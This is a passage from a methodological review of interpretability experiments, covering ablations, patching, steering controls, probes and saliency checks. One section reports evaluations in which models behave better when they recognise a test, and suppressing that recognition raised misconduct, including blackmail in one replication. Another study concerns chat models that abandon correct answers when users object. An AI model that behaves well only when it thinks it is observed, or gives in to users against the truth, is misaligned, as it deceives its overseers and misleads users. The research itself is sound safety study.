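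The plateau itself has a possible explanation in a toy model where several quantities must multiply together. With single numbers and a target of 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, and training changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc).$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of only about 0.01, because the other two factors are small. All three stay small for a long time and then rise together. If researchers hold $b$ and $c$ at 1, $a$ starts growing at a rate of 0.9 and approaches its target without a plateau. A sudden drop in the loss may therefore come from parts that would each learn smoothly if the others were already in place.

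Singh and colleagues looked for such parts by supplying different steps of the induction circuit in perfect form.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Sudden, over about 200,000 iterations |
| The attention pattern of one previous-token head | Everything else | Sudden, with a similar shape |
| All the work of the first layer | Matching and copying in the induction head | Sudden, over about 75,000 iterations |
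| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Sudden after a short plateau, over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

They conclude that three interacting parts probably produce the sudden change: the previous-token head, the matching step and the copying step. Earlier work had mostly assumed that copying was easy. Matching took longer to learn when the data had more kinds of character, but copying did not, while adding more labels slowed copying and not matching.

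Singh and colleagues contrast clamping with progress measures, which Nanda and colleagues used to study grokking. They classify progress measures as correlational, even when computing them involves an ablation at every checkpoint, because the researchers never change the course of training. In their own networks, they took each checkpoint of a normal run, supplied perfect matching, and measured how well copying worked. Copying still appeared suddenly, but it developed smoothly when they kept the clamp in place throughout training. The two results are compatible because copying in the normal run could not develop until matching did, and the progress measure alone could not reveal this dependence.

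Clamps have side effects. When Singh and colleagues forced *every* first-layer head to attend to the previous token, learning slowed severely, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. Besides copying, the clamp on copying rules out every label that is not in the context. The clamp on the first layer presents the character and its label separately, whereas a network would normally have to pick them out of a single vector. Either kind of help could shorten a plateau for reasons unrelated to the three parts.

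Holding weights fixed instead of activations works even less well. Singh and colleagues took first-layer weights from trained networks with different seeds and put them into a new network. All the trained networks had working previous-token heads, but the new network's second layer learned much faster when the weights came from a network with the same seed. Different networks write the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so a working head from one network may be hard for another network's later layers to use.

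### Reweighting the training data

Researchers can also influence which structures form by changing how much each part of the training data counts. In *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), the aim is to choose a structure first and then work out which data would promote or suppress it. The method relies on susceptibilities, which estimate how a component would respond if a particular token counted for slightly more. For component $C$ and token $y$ in context $x$,

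$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big],$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, $L$ is the average loss, and $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss when only the component's weights move. The covariance is over weights sampled near the trained ones, as in estimates of the local learning coefficient.

Wang and Murfet used the same small language model as Hoogland and colleagues. It has 16 attention heads, so each token gets 16 susceptibilities, which they reduced to one score. Tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text have strongly negative scores. Wang and Murfet then retrained the model, multiplying each token's loss by a weight that depended on its score. Tokens with scores below −2 had weight $a$, those above 0 had weight 1, and those in between had intermediate weights, so with $a=4$ a token with a score of −1 had a weight of 2.5. They trained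 four models for each of four values of $a$.

With $a=0$, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With $a=2$ and $a=4$, they formed earlier than in normal training and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Normal models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with $a=4$ often had three.

The intervention was fairly selective, but with $a=0$ the heads also responded somewhat differently to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. Loss on ordinary text was lowest with the normal weighting and highest with $a=0$, so even the models with more induction heads predicted it slightly worse than those trained with the normal weighting.

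These results show that the data control when the circuit forms, but not that the circuit produces the ability to copy. Setting $a=0$ also removes most of the reward for copying, so the result is as ambiguous as the one Şahin and colleagues got by leaving copyable tokens out of the loss.

In their other main experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control which rule a network learns. They used Li and colleagues' bracket task, where both the equal-count rule and the nested rule fit the training data. They looked for training strings whose susceptibilities differed greatly between networks that followed different rules. One type is correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, like `(())))`. Both rules label these strings false, so adding more of them does not directly favour either rule.

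They replaced thousands of other false strings with strings of this type and trained 100 new networks. All 100 learned the equal-count rule, and their average accuracy on unfamiliar strings was 0.004, compared with 0.310 on the original data. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets instead raised the average to 0.497.

Wang and Murfet therefore found a way to get more networks to follow the nested rule, at least in one small task. However, they did not manipulate the heads that Li and colleagues used for their forecasts, so it is still unclear whether those heads help produce the rule.

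The theory was also only partly right. Wang and Murfet designed the almost-equal strings to raise the local learning coefficient of equal-count solutions, which should have made training less likely to reach them. The strings instead lowered the coefficient for both equal-count and nested solutions, and lowered it more for the nested ones. Training moved in the predicted direction, but for a different reason than they expected. They suggest that their theory, which describes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large. A successful training-time intervention therefore doesn't by itself confirm the explanation that led researchers to try it.

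The method is expensive, too. Computing the susceptibilities for the language-model experiment cost about 500 times as much as training the model once.

### Attention maps from a later checkpoint

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, asked what a model lacks just before an ability appears. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each using a different seed. They tested each ability on a single prompt. One prompt gave a series of numbers and then repeated all but the last number, and others tested completing a numbered list and the task about Mary and John. The same ability appeared at very different times with different seeds. On average it appeared earlier in larger models, and in some small models it never appeared.

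The patching procedure compares two neighbouring checkpoints, which are usually 1,000 training steps apart.

1. Find the first checkpoint at which the correct token is the model's most likely answer. This is the later model, and the checkpoint before it is the earlier model.
2. Run the later model on the prompt and save every head's attention map, the table of weights from each position to each other position.
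3. Run the earlier model on the same prompt, replacing the attention map of one head with the later model's map. The head still uses its own value vectors. Record how much the probability of the correct token rises, and repeat for every head.
4. Discard heads whose attention to the first token of the prompt has increased at every position, since this common habit says little about the task.
5. Rank the remaining heads and patch up to 16 of the best at once.

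Patching more heads raised the probability further, and patching 16 recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could therefore already use the right attention patterns, though it did not yet produce them. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning these patterns is the bottleneck for the ability.

They report no control in which they patched randomly chosen heads. They use a random baseline only to test whether different copying prompts pick out the same heads. In the 410-million-parameter model, the overlap between the sets of 16 heads averaged 0.229, compared with 0.048 for random sets. This suggests that the selection is not just noise, but it doesn't show how much of the recovery depends on selecting those heads.

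The missing control matters because Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The 16 heads are also a third of the 48 in the 70-million-parameter model, and perhaps any large set of attention maps from a better model would help. If random sets worked nearly as well, attention could still be the bottleneck, but there would be little reason to credit these particular heads. A fair comparison would require choosing the heads on some prompts, testing them on others, and patching equally many random heads from the same layers.

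An attention map can also reflect computation done by other components. In the circuit for Mary and John, the name movers attend to "Mary" because heads in earlier layers steer them away from "John". Copying a name mover's map into the earlier model therefore supplies the result of that computation, even if the model lacked the heads that perform it. Putting the later model's value vectors or MLP outputs into the earlier model would show whether attention maps are special, but Baherwani and colleagues report no such test.

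Baherwani and colleagues tested the bottleneck during training, in small transformers on artificial tasks where the right attention pattern is known. In the linear-map task, the input is 16 random bits and the output is another 16. Each output bit is 0 if the sum of a fixed set of a few input bits is even, and 1 if it is odd. A matrix $A$ records which input bits each output bit depends on, so it is also the ideal attention pattern. They added $c\cdot A$, for a constant $c$, to every head's attention scores before the network converted the scores into weights.

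When each output depended on eight of the 16 inputs, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but a network with the bias learned the task in under 1,000. The bias also eliminated the plateau in a second task, where the network had to find a small group of neighbouring cells in a long row. Lengthening the row made the plateau much longer for the ordinary network but had no effect on the network with the bias.

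This is stronger evidence for a bottleneck than the patching, because it changes what happens during training and the researchers know the correct pattern in advance. However, they chose these tasks because finding the right inputs is the hard part, and they warn that patterns that depend on the text's content, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently. The bias also tests only the effect of supplying the attention pattern. Singh and colleagues supplied each half of the induction circuit in turn and found a plateau when the network had to learn matching but none when it had to learn only copying. The equivalent test here would supply everything except the attention pattern and check whether the plateau remained.

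## The case for matched ablations

Removing any part of a trained network often makes its output worse. Some researchers therefore hold that an ablation is evidence about a component only to the extent that its effect exceeds that of comparable damage elsewhere. In a matched ablation, they remove other components that resemble the target in number, layer or size, and measure the same outcome. The comparison can reverse a conclusion, as when Ranadive and colleagues found that removing class-selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones.

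The same reasoning applies to patching, as with Baherwani and colleagues' 16 attention maps, and to changes in training. For example, a model trained with copyable tokens left out of the loss should be compared with one trained with the same number of random tokens left out.

### What the comparison holds equal

The simplest way to match ablations is by number of components. Removing five heads usually does more damage than removing one, so the fair comparison for five chosen heads is five random ones.

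Depth also matters because every later layer can use the first layer's output, so damage to the first layer may spread further than damage near the end of the network. A layer-matched control contains the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set.

Even within a layer, some components write much larger vectors to the residual stream than others, so removing them changes the stream more. In a size-matched control, researchers make a change of the same length (norm) at the same place, but in a different direction.

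Controls can also mislead if some of the comparison heads do the same job as the chosen ones. Removing them will then hurt performance too, and the chosen heads will look no more important than the controls. Researchers can avoid this by excluding components that correlate with the target, as Yin and Steinhardt did to separate induction heads from a rival type of head.

Finally, the fourth rung of Huang's ladder requires a comparison with an unrelated task, to show whether the damage is specific.

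### Held-out data and the p-value

Researchers often test the components that scored highest in a search, and those scores are partly due to luck. Suppose none of a model's 144 heads has any effect, but each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The five highest scores would still average about 0.2 nats. If researchers measured the same five heads again on new data, the scores would average about zero.

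In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for attention heads whose activations predict whether a chat model is about to abandon a correct answer because the user objects. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the best of 784 heads scored 0.840, where 0.5 is chance. But when they shuffled the outcomes to remove any real relationship with the activations, the best head still scored at least 0.821 in about one shuffle in 20.

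The remedy is to choose components on one set of examples, the discovery set, and measure their effect on another, the held-out set. Researchers can then draw $B$ control sets of components and count the number $k$ whose effect is at least as large as that of the chosen set. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

If none of 1,000 control sets has at least as large an effect as the chosen set when ablated, $p = 1/1001 \approx 0.001$. The numerator and denominator each include an extra one because the chosen set is treated as one more possible draw. Without this correction, $p$ would be zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

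### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang applied these controls to GPT-2 small and first found a mistake in the ablation. An existing program zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the output projection had mixed the heads. Suppose two heads compute $a$ and $b$, and the projection writes $a+b$ to one channel and $a-b$ to another. Zeroing the first channel leaves $a-b$, so it removes neither head.

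Across the 144 heads, the effects of the faulty ablation correlated at only 0.057 with those of the correct one. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A comparison with random heads might not have exposed the error, because the program would have ablated those incorrectly too.

For the corrected experiment, Huang used 200 sequences, half for discovery and half held out. Each sequence had four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth word. Huang zeroed each head in turn and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell, then selected the five heads with the largest effects on the discovery half.

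Huang compared these heads with 1,000 random sets of five and 1,000 layer-matched sets, and repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads. To test specificity, Huang also measured the heads' effect on simple addition and subtracted it from their effect on copying.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing a chosen head, copying | 0.412 nats | 0.586 nats |
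| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Chosen heads, copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus addition | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

An increase in loss of 0.412 nats means the correct word's probability falls by about a third. In GPT-2 small, no control set of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen heads, so $p = 0.001$ for both comparisons. The figures are average effects of removing heads one at a time. Huang built the control sets by resampling those single-head effects and never removed five heads together.

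Task specificity did not hold in GPT-2 small. Ablating the chosen heads raised the loss by 0.412 nats on copying and 0.273 nats on addition, a difference of 0.139 nats. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had at least as large a difference in the same direction ($p = 0.078$). In a single larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$). The heads in DistilGPT2 did pass the task-specificity test.

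This is one reason Huang does not claim that the five heads in GPT-2 small perform induction. Another is that zero ablation creates unnatural activations, which may cause some of the damage. Three of the five heads are also in the first layer, where induction heads cannot form. They may do something more general with the words, which would also explain the damage to addition.

### Accuracy at the floor and near the ceiling

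GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying sequences correctly and none of the additions. No ablation could lower its accuracy on addition, so every ablation would look harmless to that task. Accuracy on copying would fall only if an ablation made a wrong word more probable than the right one. If the probability of the right word drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and the next-best word has a probability of 0.3, accuracy stays the same although the loss rises by 0.69 nats.

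Huang used log-probability because it shows such changes. On copying, it averaged −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44, so the model was nearly always right but not very confident.

Log-probability doesn't fully solve the problem with addition, though. A model that cannot add has no working addition mechanism for an ablation to disrupt, and its log-probabilities may mostly reflect how common each number is in its training data. Specificity would be easier to judge by comparing copying with another task that the model does about equally well.

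### Perturbations of equal size

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) asked how much of an ablation's effect comes from losing what the block computes and how much comes from disturbing the network at that point. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which carry information along a sequence of image patches in a running state.

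Mean ablation of a block adds the perturbation $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the residual stream, where $x$ is the block's output and $\bar x$ is its average. For the size-matched null, they shuffled the channels of $\Delta$ before adding it. If $\Delta$ is (3, −1, 0), for example, a shuffled version is (0, 3, −1), which has the same length but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They measured the content effect,

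$$C = \text{accuracy after the null} - \text{accuracy after the real ablation},$$

on 50,000 images, averaging the null over ten shuffles. A positive $C$ means that losing the block's own output hurts more than an equally large disturbance.

The smallest model, MambaVision-T, has 12 such blocks. Removing the first attention block in the third of the network's four stages lowers accuracy the most, by 1.13 percentage points. An ordinary ablation study would rank this block as the most important, but the shuffled perturbation lowers accuracy by 1.29 points at the same place. The block's high rank seems to come from the size of the perturbation and how sensitive the network is at that position. Sensitivity varies widely within the network. Removing one attention block lowered accuracy by 0.58 points and removing one Mamba block lowered it by 0.08, although the two perturbations were about the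 same relative size.

Averaged over all 12 blocks, $C$ was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. This was well within the margin of 0.10 that Kousar and Zia had set after a pilot and before the main runs. A second null, which randomly flips the signs of the channels but keeps their magnitudes, gave nearly the same average.

An average near zero can hide large effects of opposite sign. In Swin-T, an attention-only classifier, $C$ averaged 0.07 points although eight of the 12 blocks had significant content effects. Results for single blocks are therefore more informative than the average. In MambaVision-T, only one block had a significant effect, of 0.19 points. Real ablations exceeded their nulls by up to 1.0 point in Swin-T and 4.2 in DeiT-Small, another attention-only model, so the test can detect content effects.

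Ablating MambaVision's blocks also does little damage, which leaves little room for a content effect. Kousar and Zia therefore divided the typical content effect by the typical damage. The ratio was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure, MambaVision-T resembles Swin-T, and DeiT-Small is the exception.

The blocks' content became much more visible when the researchers removed all blocks of one type together. Perturbations from different blocks may point in similar directions and add up. Two aligned vectors of length 1 sum to a vector of length 2, while two perpendicular ones sum to a vector of length about 1.4. So the researchers used two nulls for these group ablations. One shuffled each block separately, which destroys the alignment, and the other applied the same shuffle to all blocks in a stage, which preserves it.

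| Accuracy lost in MambaVision-T (points) | Six Mamba blocks | Six attention blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the six single ablations | 1.06 | 2.96 |
| All six removed together | 3.90 | 20.58 |
| All six disturbed, separate shuffles | 1.27 | 4.22 |
| All six disturbed, shared shuffles | 1.80 | 7.81 |

Without the shared shuffles, the attention blocks' content would have appeared to contribute 16.4 points instead of 12.8. Most of the damage remains under the stricter comparison, so the small content effects of single blocks do not mean that the blocks compute nothing useful.

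These experiments also show a drawback of preferring log-probability. Almost every block in MambaVision-T had a significant content effect by that measure, some positive and some negative, but the correct class's rank among the 1,000 classes changed about equally under real and shuffled perturbations. Kousar and Zia conclude that the blocks alter the model's confidence more than its ordering of the answers. Removing one block raised the correct class's log-probability on average but lowered accuracy. Researchers who use log-probability to avoid floor and ceiling effects therefore need a second measure, such as rank, to tell when only the model's confidence has changed.

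### Rejected and random directions

Many claims about mechanisms concern a direction in activation space. Researchers can remove the direction by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs. A large enough change of either kind can disrupt a model regardless of what the direction represents, so these experiments need controls too.

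Aamir and Bin Adil used a rejected direction as a negative control. For each of eight chat models, they computed a direction as the average difference in activations between conversations where the model gave in to a user's objection and conversations where it kept its correct answer. They accepted a direction only if it separated the two outcomes with a score of at least 0.70 (chance is 0.5) on questions not used to fit it.

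The direction from Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.778. Removing it at every layer lowered the rate at which the model switched to a wrong answer on held-out questions from 17.8% to 13.0%, a fall of 4.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). The rejected direction, from the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.632. Removing it lowered the rate by 2.1 points, with an interval from a 5.9-point fall to a 2.1-point rise.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the first effect is not just generic disruption, but this control is too weak to establish that. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, and their intervals imply a standard error about as large. The control also differs in both model and direction. Llama-3.1-8B gives a clearer contrast, since removing its direction, which barely passed at 0.710, *raised* the rate by 1.4 points. This suggests that the procedure doesn't lower the rate in every model, but Llama may react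 differently to damage. A matched control would remove random directions from the same layers of Qwen2.5-7B, using directions whose removal changes the activations by about as much.

Anthropic used random directions in a safety assessment of its own model, reported in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). It wanted to find out whether the model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic gave the model 100 artificial scenarios with an opportunity for misconduct. The model said it suspected a test in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none.

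They then suppressed several directions associated with recognising tests. Some came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions that should each correspond to a recognisable feature. Others came from the difference between the activations for two contrasting sentences, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. Misconduct rose to 8–9% for the most effective directions and stayed between 0% and 5% for most.

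As a control, the researchers steered along ten random autoencoder directions with the same norm as the chosen ones. The random directions had smaller effects on how often the model mentioned tests, and misconduct stayed at zero. Anthropic takes this as evidence against the idea that any strong perturbation makes the model misbehave.

The comparison is useful but coarse. With ten controls, the smallest possible p-value for any one direction is 1/11 (about 0.09), although several chosen directions had effects that none of the random ones had. The researchers adjusted the steering strength informally to produce large effects without garbled text. They also did not standardise the norms of the sentence-based directions, so the random controls match only the autoencoder directions in size. They could not definitively rule out that a direction for recognising tests also carries something about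 good behaviour, which random directions would not reveal.

Anthropic (2026) studied test recognition again, this time in Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage, apparently from that model's system card, which says that one steering direction raised misconduct, while the other directions and the random controls had "substantially smaller effects". A replication by the UK AI Security Institute may be less reassuring. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that a direction based on sentences about bookshelves changed the open model GLM-5's rate of blackmail about as much as one based on tests.

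### Matches that are too easy or too strict

Most heads in GPT-2 small have little effect on copying, so a control set of random heads is too easy to beat. Huang also chose the heads to test by their effect, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974). The top five on one half were therefore nearly certain to beat random sets on the other, and $p = 0.001$ shows little more than that the heads differ consistently. The result would mean more if Huang had chosen the heads by a diagnostic such as the prefix-matching score, because heads chosen that way need not have large effects.

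Random directions can be an even weaker control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any particular direction the network uses is typically about 1/64, so the two are nearly orthogonal. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors left a model's score for using analogies at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. Anthropic's random autoencoder features are a stronger control than arbitrary directions because the autoencoder learned them from the model's activations.

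Random directions sometimes have effects, and when they do, a single one is a poor guide to the rest. The random direction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lowered the outcome measure by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and 7.81 at another. The chosen direction's effects still differed from those of the random direction by 18 to 34 points in the intended way. Results also vary between shuffles. For one block of Swin-T, the content effect was 1.65 points with a single shuffle but 0.32 when Kousar and Zia averaged over ten.

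Even when a steering vector has a much larger effect than random vectors, the comparison may not explain why. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of the same norm. The steering vectors' advantage averaged 4.94 standard deviations with the original answer format, but it was zero when the researchers reversed the answers. The random vectors could show that steering had an unusual effect, but it took the reversal to show that the effect depended on how the answers were encoded.

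A control can also be so strict that it hides a real effect, because it does extra damage of its own. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled perturbation reduced accuracy by 10.1 points, while the real ablation reduced it by 1.4. Shuffling can move large values into channels that normally carry small ones, which may be more disruptive than losing the layer's output. Resample ablation avoids that problem, but the perturbation sizes no longer match, because the difference between two independent samples is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as one sample's distance from the average.

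Other controls are too strict because they retain part of the target. Flipping signs at random leaves about half the channels as they are in the real ablation. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines a similar problem in steering, where randomising signs when building a steering vector may leave some of the original direction in the control. Suppose a steering vector is the average of ten differences that share a common part. If random signs leave seven differences positive and make three negative, the control retains (7 − 3)/10, or 40%, of that common part.

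How strict a control needs to be depends on the claim. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares the vector for one ethical framework with the vector for a rival framework, built from the same data by the same method. Random directions are a reasonable control for the claim that such a vector makes a model reason more about ethics. They are too weak a control for the claim that it promotes one framework in particular, because a vector for ethical reasoning in general would also beat them. If the rival's vector works equally well, the narrower claim fails, but the broader one may still be true.

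## The case for scrambling controls and untrained networks

A matched ablation compares one part of a trained network with other parts of it. In a scrambling control, researchers instead shuffle or randomise something to destroy the structure they are studying, then repeat the experiment. If their method still finds the structure, the original finding was not evidence for it. If the network still performs as well, its performance did not depend on the structure.

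Random-head ablations and the resampling in causal scrubbing rest on similar reasoning, but researchers can scramble much more than a trained network's components.

| What researchers scramble | What stays the same | What they destroy |
|---|---|---|
| The labels a probe learns | The network, the text and how common each label is | The link between labels and grammar |
| The word order of the training text | Which words share a sentence | Most information about order |
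| The labels an image classifier learns | The images and the architecture | The link between images and labels |
| The network's weights | The architecture and the inputs | Whatever training put in those weights |
| A model's hidden reasoning states | The number of states and roughly their size | Information about the current problem |

### Random labels and selectivity

A probe is a trained classifier, so its accuracy partly reflects what the probe has learned. Suppose a probe has to name each word's part of speech from a network's activations. If the activations identify the word, a large probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner, and score well even if the network does nothing with parts of speech.

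Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. In their control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The only way to learn such labels is to memorise them word by word. They defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}.$$

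On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second can learn nearly arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

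Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which would raise the probe's accuracy even if the layer represented grammar no better. They also put ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network. The probe scored 96.3% there, only 0.3 points below the second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity on the untrained network was only 20.6, which suggests that the probe relied more on memorised words.

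Some researchers doubt that random labels are a fair comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal model for such a task is a pure memoriser, quite unlike the ideal model for natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning a probe for selectivity by measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and the effort of learning the labels.

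### Amnesic probing

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which adds an intervention to test whether the network uses that information.

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a layer's activations.
2. Remove the direction that the probe relies on. For an activation $h$ and a direction $w$ of length 1, the new activation is $h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w$. If $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), then $h'$ is (0, 4).
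3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and remove its direction too. Continue until no linear probe can predict the property better than guessing.
4. Let the rest of the network run on the altered activations, and measure how much worse it predicts words.
5. Repeat the measurement after removing the same number of random directions from the original activations.

The last step is the control. If the network's accuracy falls by 30 points in step 4 and by 25 in step 5, most of the damage comes from losing that many dimensions, whatever they represented. Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much the model depended on that property.

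The random directions match the probe's directions in number, but not necessarily in how much of the activation they carry. In a space with 768 dimensions, like BERT's, removing one random direction takes away 1/768 of an activation's squared length on average, while a direction selected by a probe may carry much more. Removing the probe's direction may also remove related information, since a direction that separates nouns from verbs probably carries some information about meaning too. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the true labels back and retrained it slightly. If its predictions recover, losing the property itself probably caused the damage.

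### Shuffled word order

Probes had convinced many researchers that models such as BERT learn grammar. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much a model can learn from text with almost no grammar. They trained RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, on books and Wikipedia after shuffling each sentence so that no word kept its place. In milder versions, they kept groups of two, three or four words together and shuffled the groups. They also trained a model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes information about which words occur together.

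They then trained each model further on ordinary text for several language tasks. The question task in the table is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. The paraphrase task uses pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, so word order should matter. The verb test involves no further training and checks whether the model prefers the correct singular or plural verb, so guessing scores 50%.

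| Original training text | Questions | Paraphrases | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.5% | 94.5% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled in groups of four words | 91.7% | 94.3% | 66.9% |
| Shuffled word by word | 89.1% | 89.7% | 59.0% |
| Random words | 66.9% | 58.6% | 65.4% |

Across the tasks scored by accuracy, the model trained on fully shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points lower on average than the normal one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps mostly because the model learns which words occur together. Word order can still matter for the tasks, because the models could learn about it from the ordinary text in the second stage. When the researchers shuffled that text too, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks.

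The probe results are more damaging. A probe that reconstructs which words depend on which scored 87.0% on the normal model, 79.4% on the shuffled one and 80.1% on the one trained on random words. Anyone who saw only the last score might conclude that this model had learned a good deal of syntax, although its training text contained no real sentences. The gap between the normal and shuffled models was much larger on the verb test.

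But shuffling had not removed all information about order. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) points out that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together in the right order, so it was still useful for the model to learn about neighbouring positions. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations which of two words came first in a normal sentence. It was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model and 71.8% for the shuffled one, but only 50.2% for a model with no information about position.

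Some traces remained even when the tokens themselves were shuffled. A short sentence has few possible orders, so the original pairs often survive by chance. Some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", are also more common in short sentences, so word choice is related to where the sentence ends.

The effect of shuffling depends as much on the task as on the kind of shuffle. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, found that the words of a sentence can rarely be rearranged to say something substantially different. A model can therefore do well on many tasks without knowing the order. But in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", order determines who "he" is. Ravishankar and colleagues found that training on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points on tasks that include sentences like this one, compared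 with 1.75 on two less demanding tasks.

### Random weights

A saliency map shades the pixels of an image that matter most to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backprop gives cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as it computes the gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the classifier has learned.

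The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the original. The second trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

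For some other methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the pixel values, so a bird in the photograph stayed visible in its map after they randomised many layers. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high if they ignored the sign of each value, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

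Researchers have run a similar test on the directions that sparse autoencoders find in activations. In the usual automatic evaluation, a language model reads text on which a direction is active and writes a description of the direction. The description scores well if a language model can use it to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

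Descriptions for the random copies often scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the network could no longer identify repeated words. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

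Heap and colleagues were able to separate trained from random models with a simple additional measure, the number of different tokens each direction responds to. In trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, most directions in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. The autoencoders had therefore picked up a difference that the usual scores did not show.

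### Replaced reasoning states

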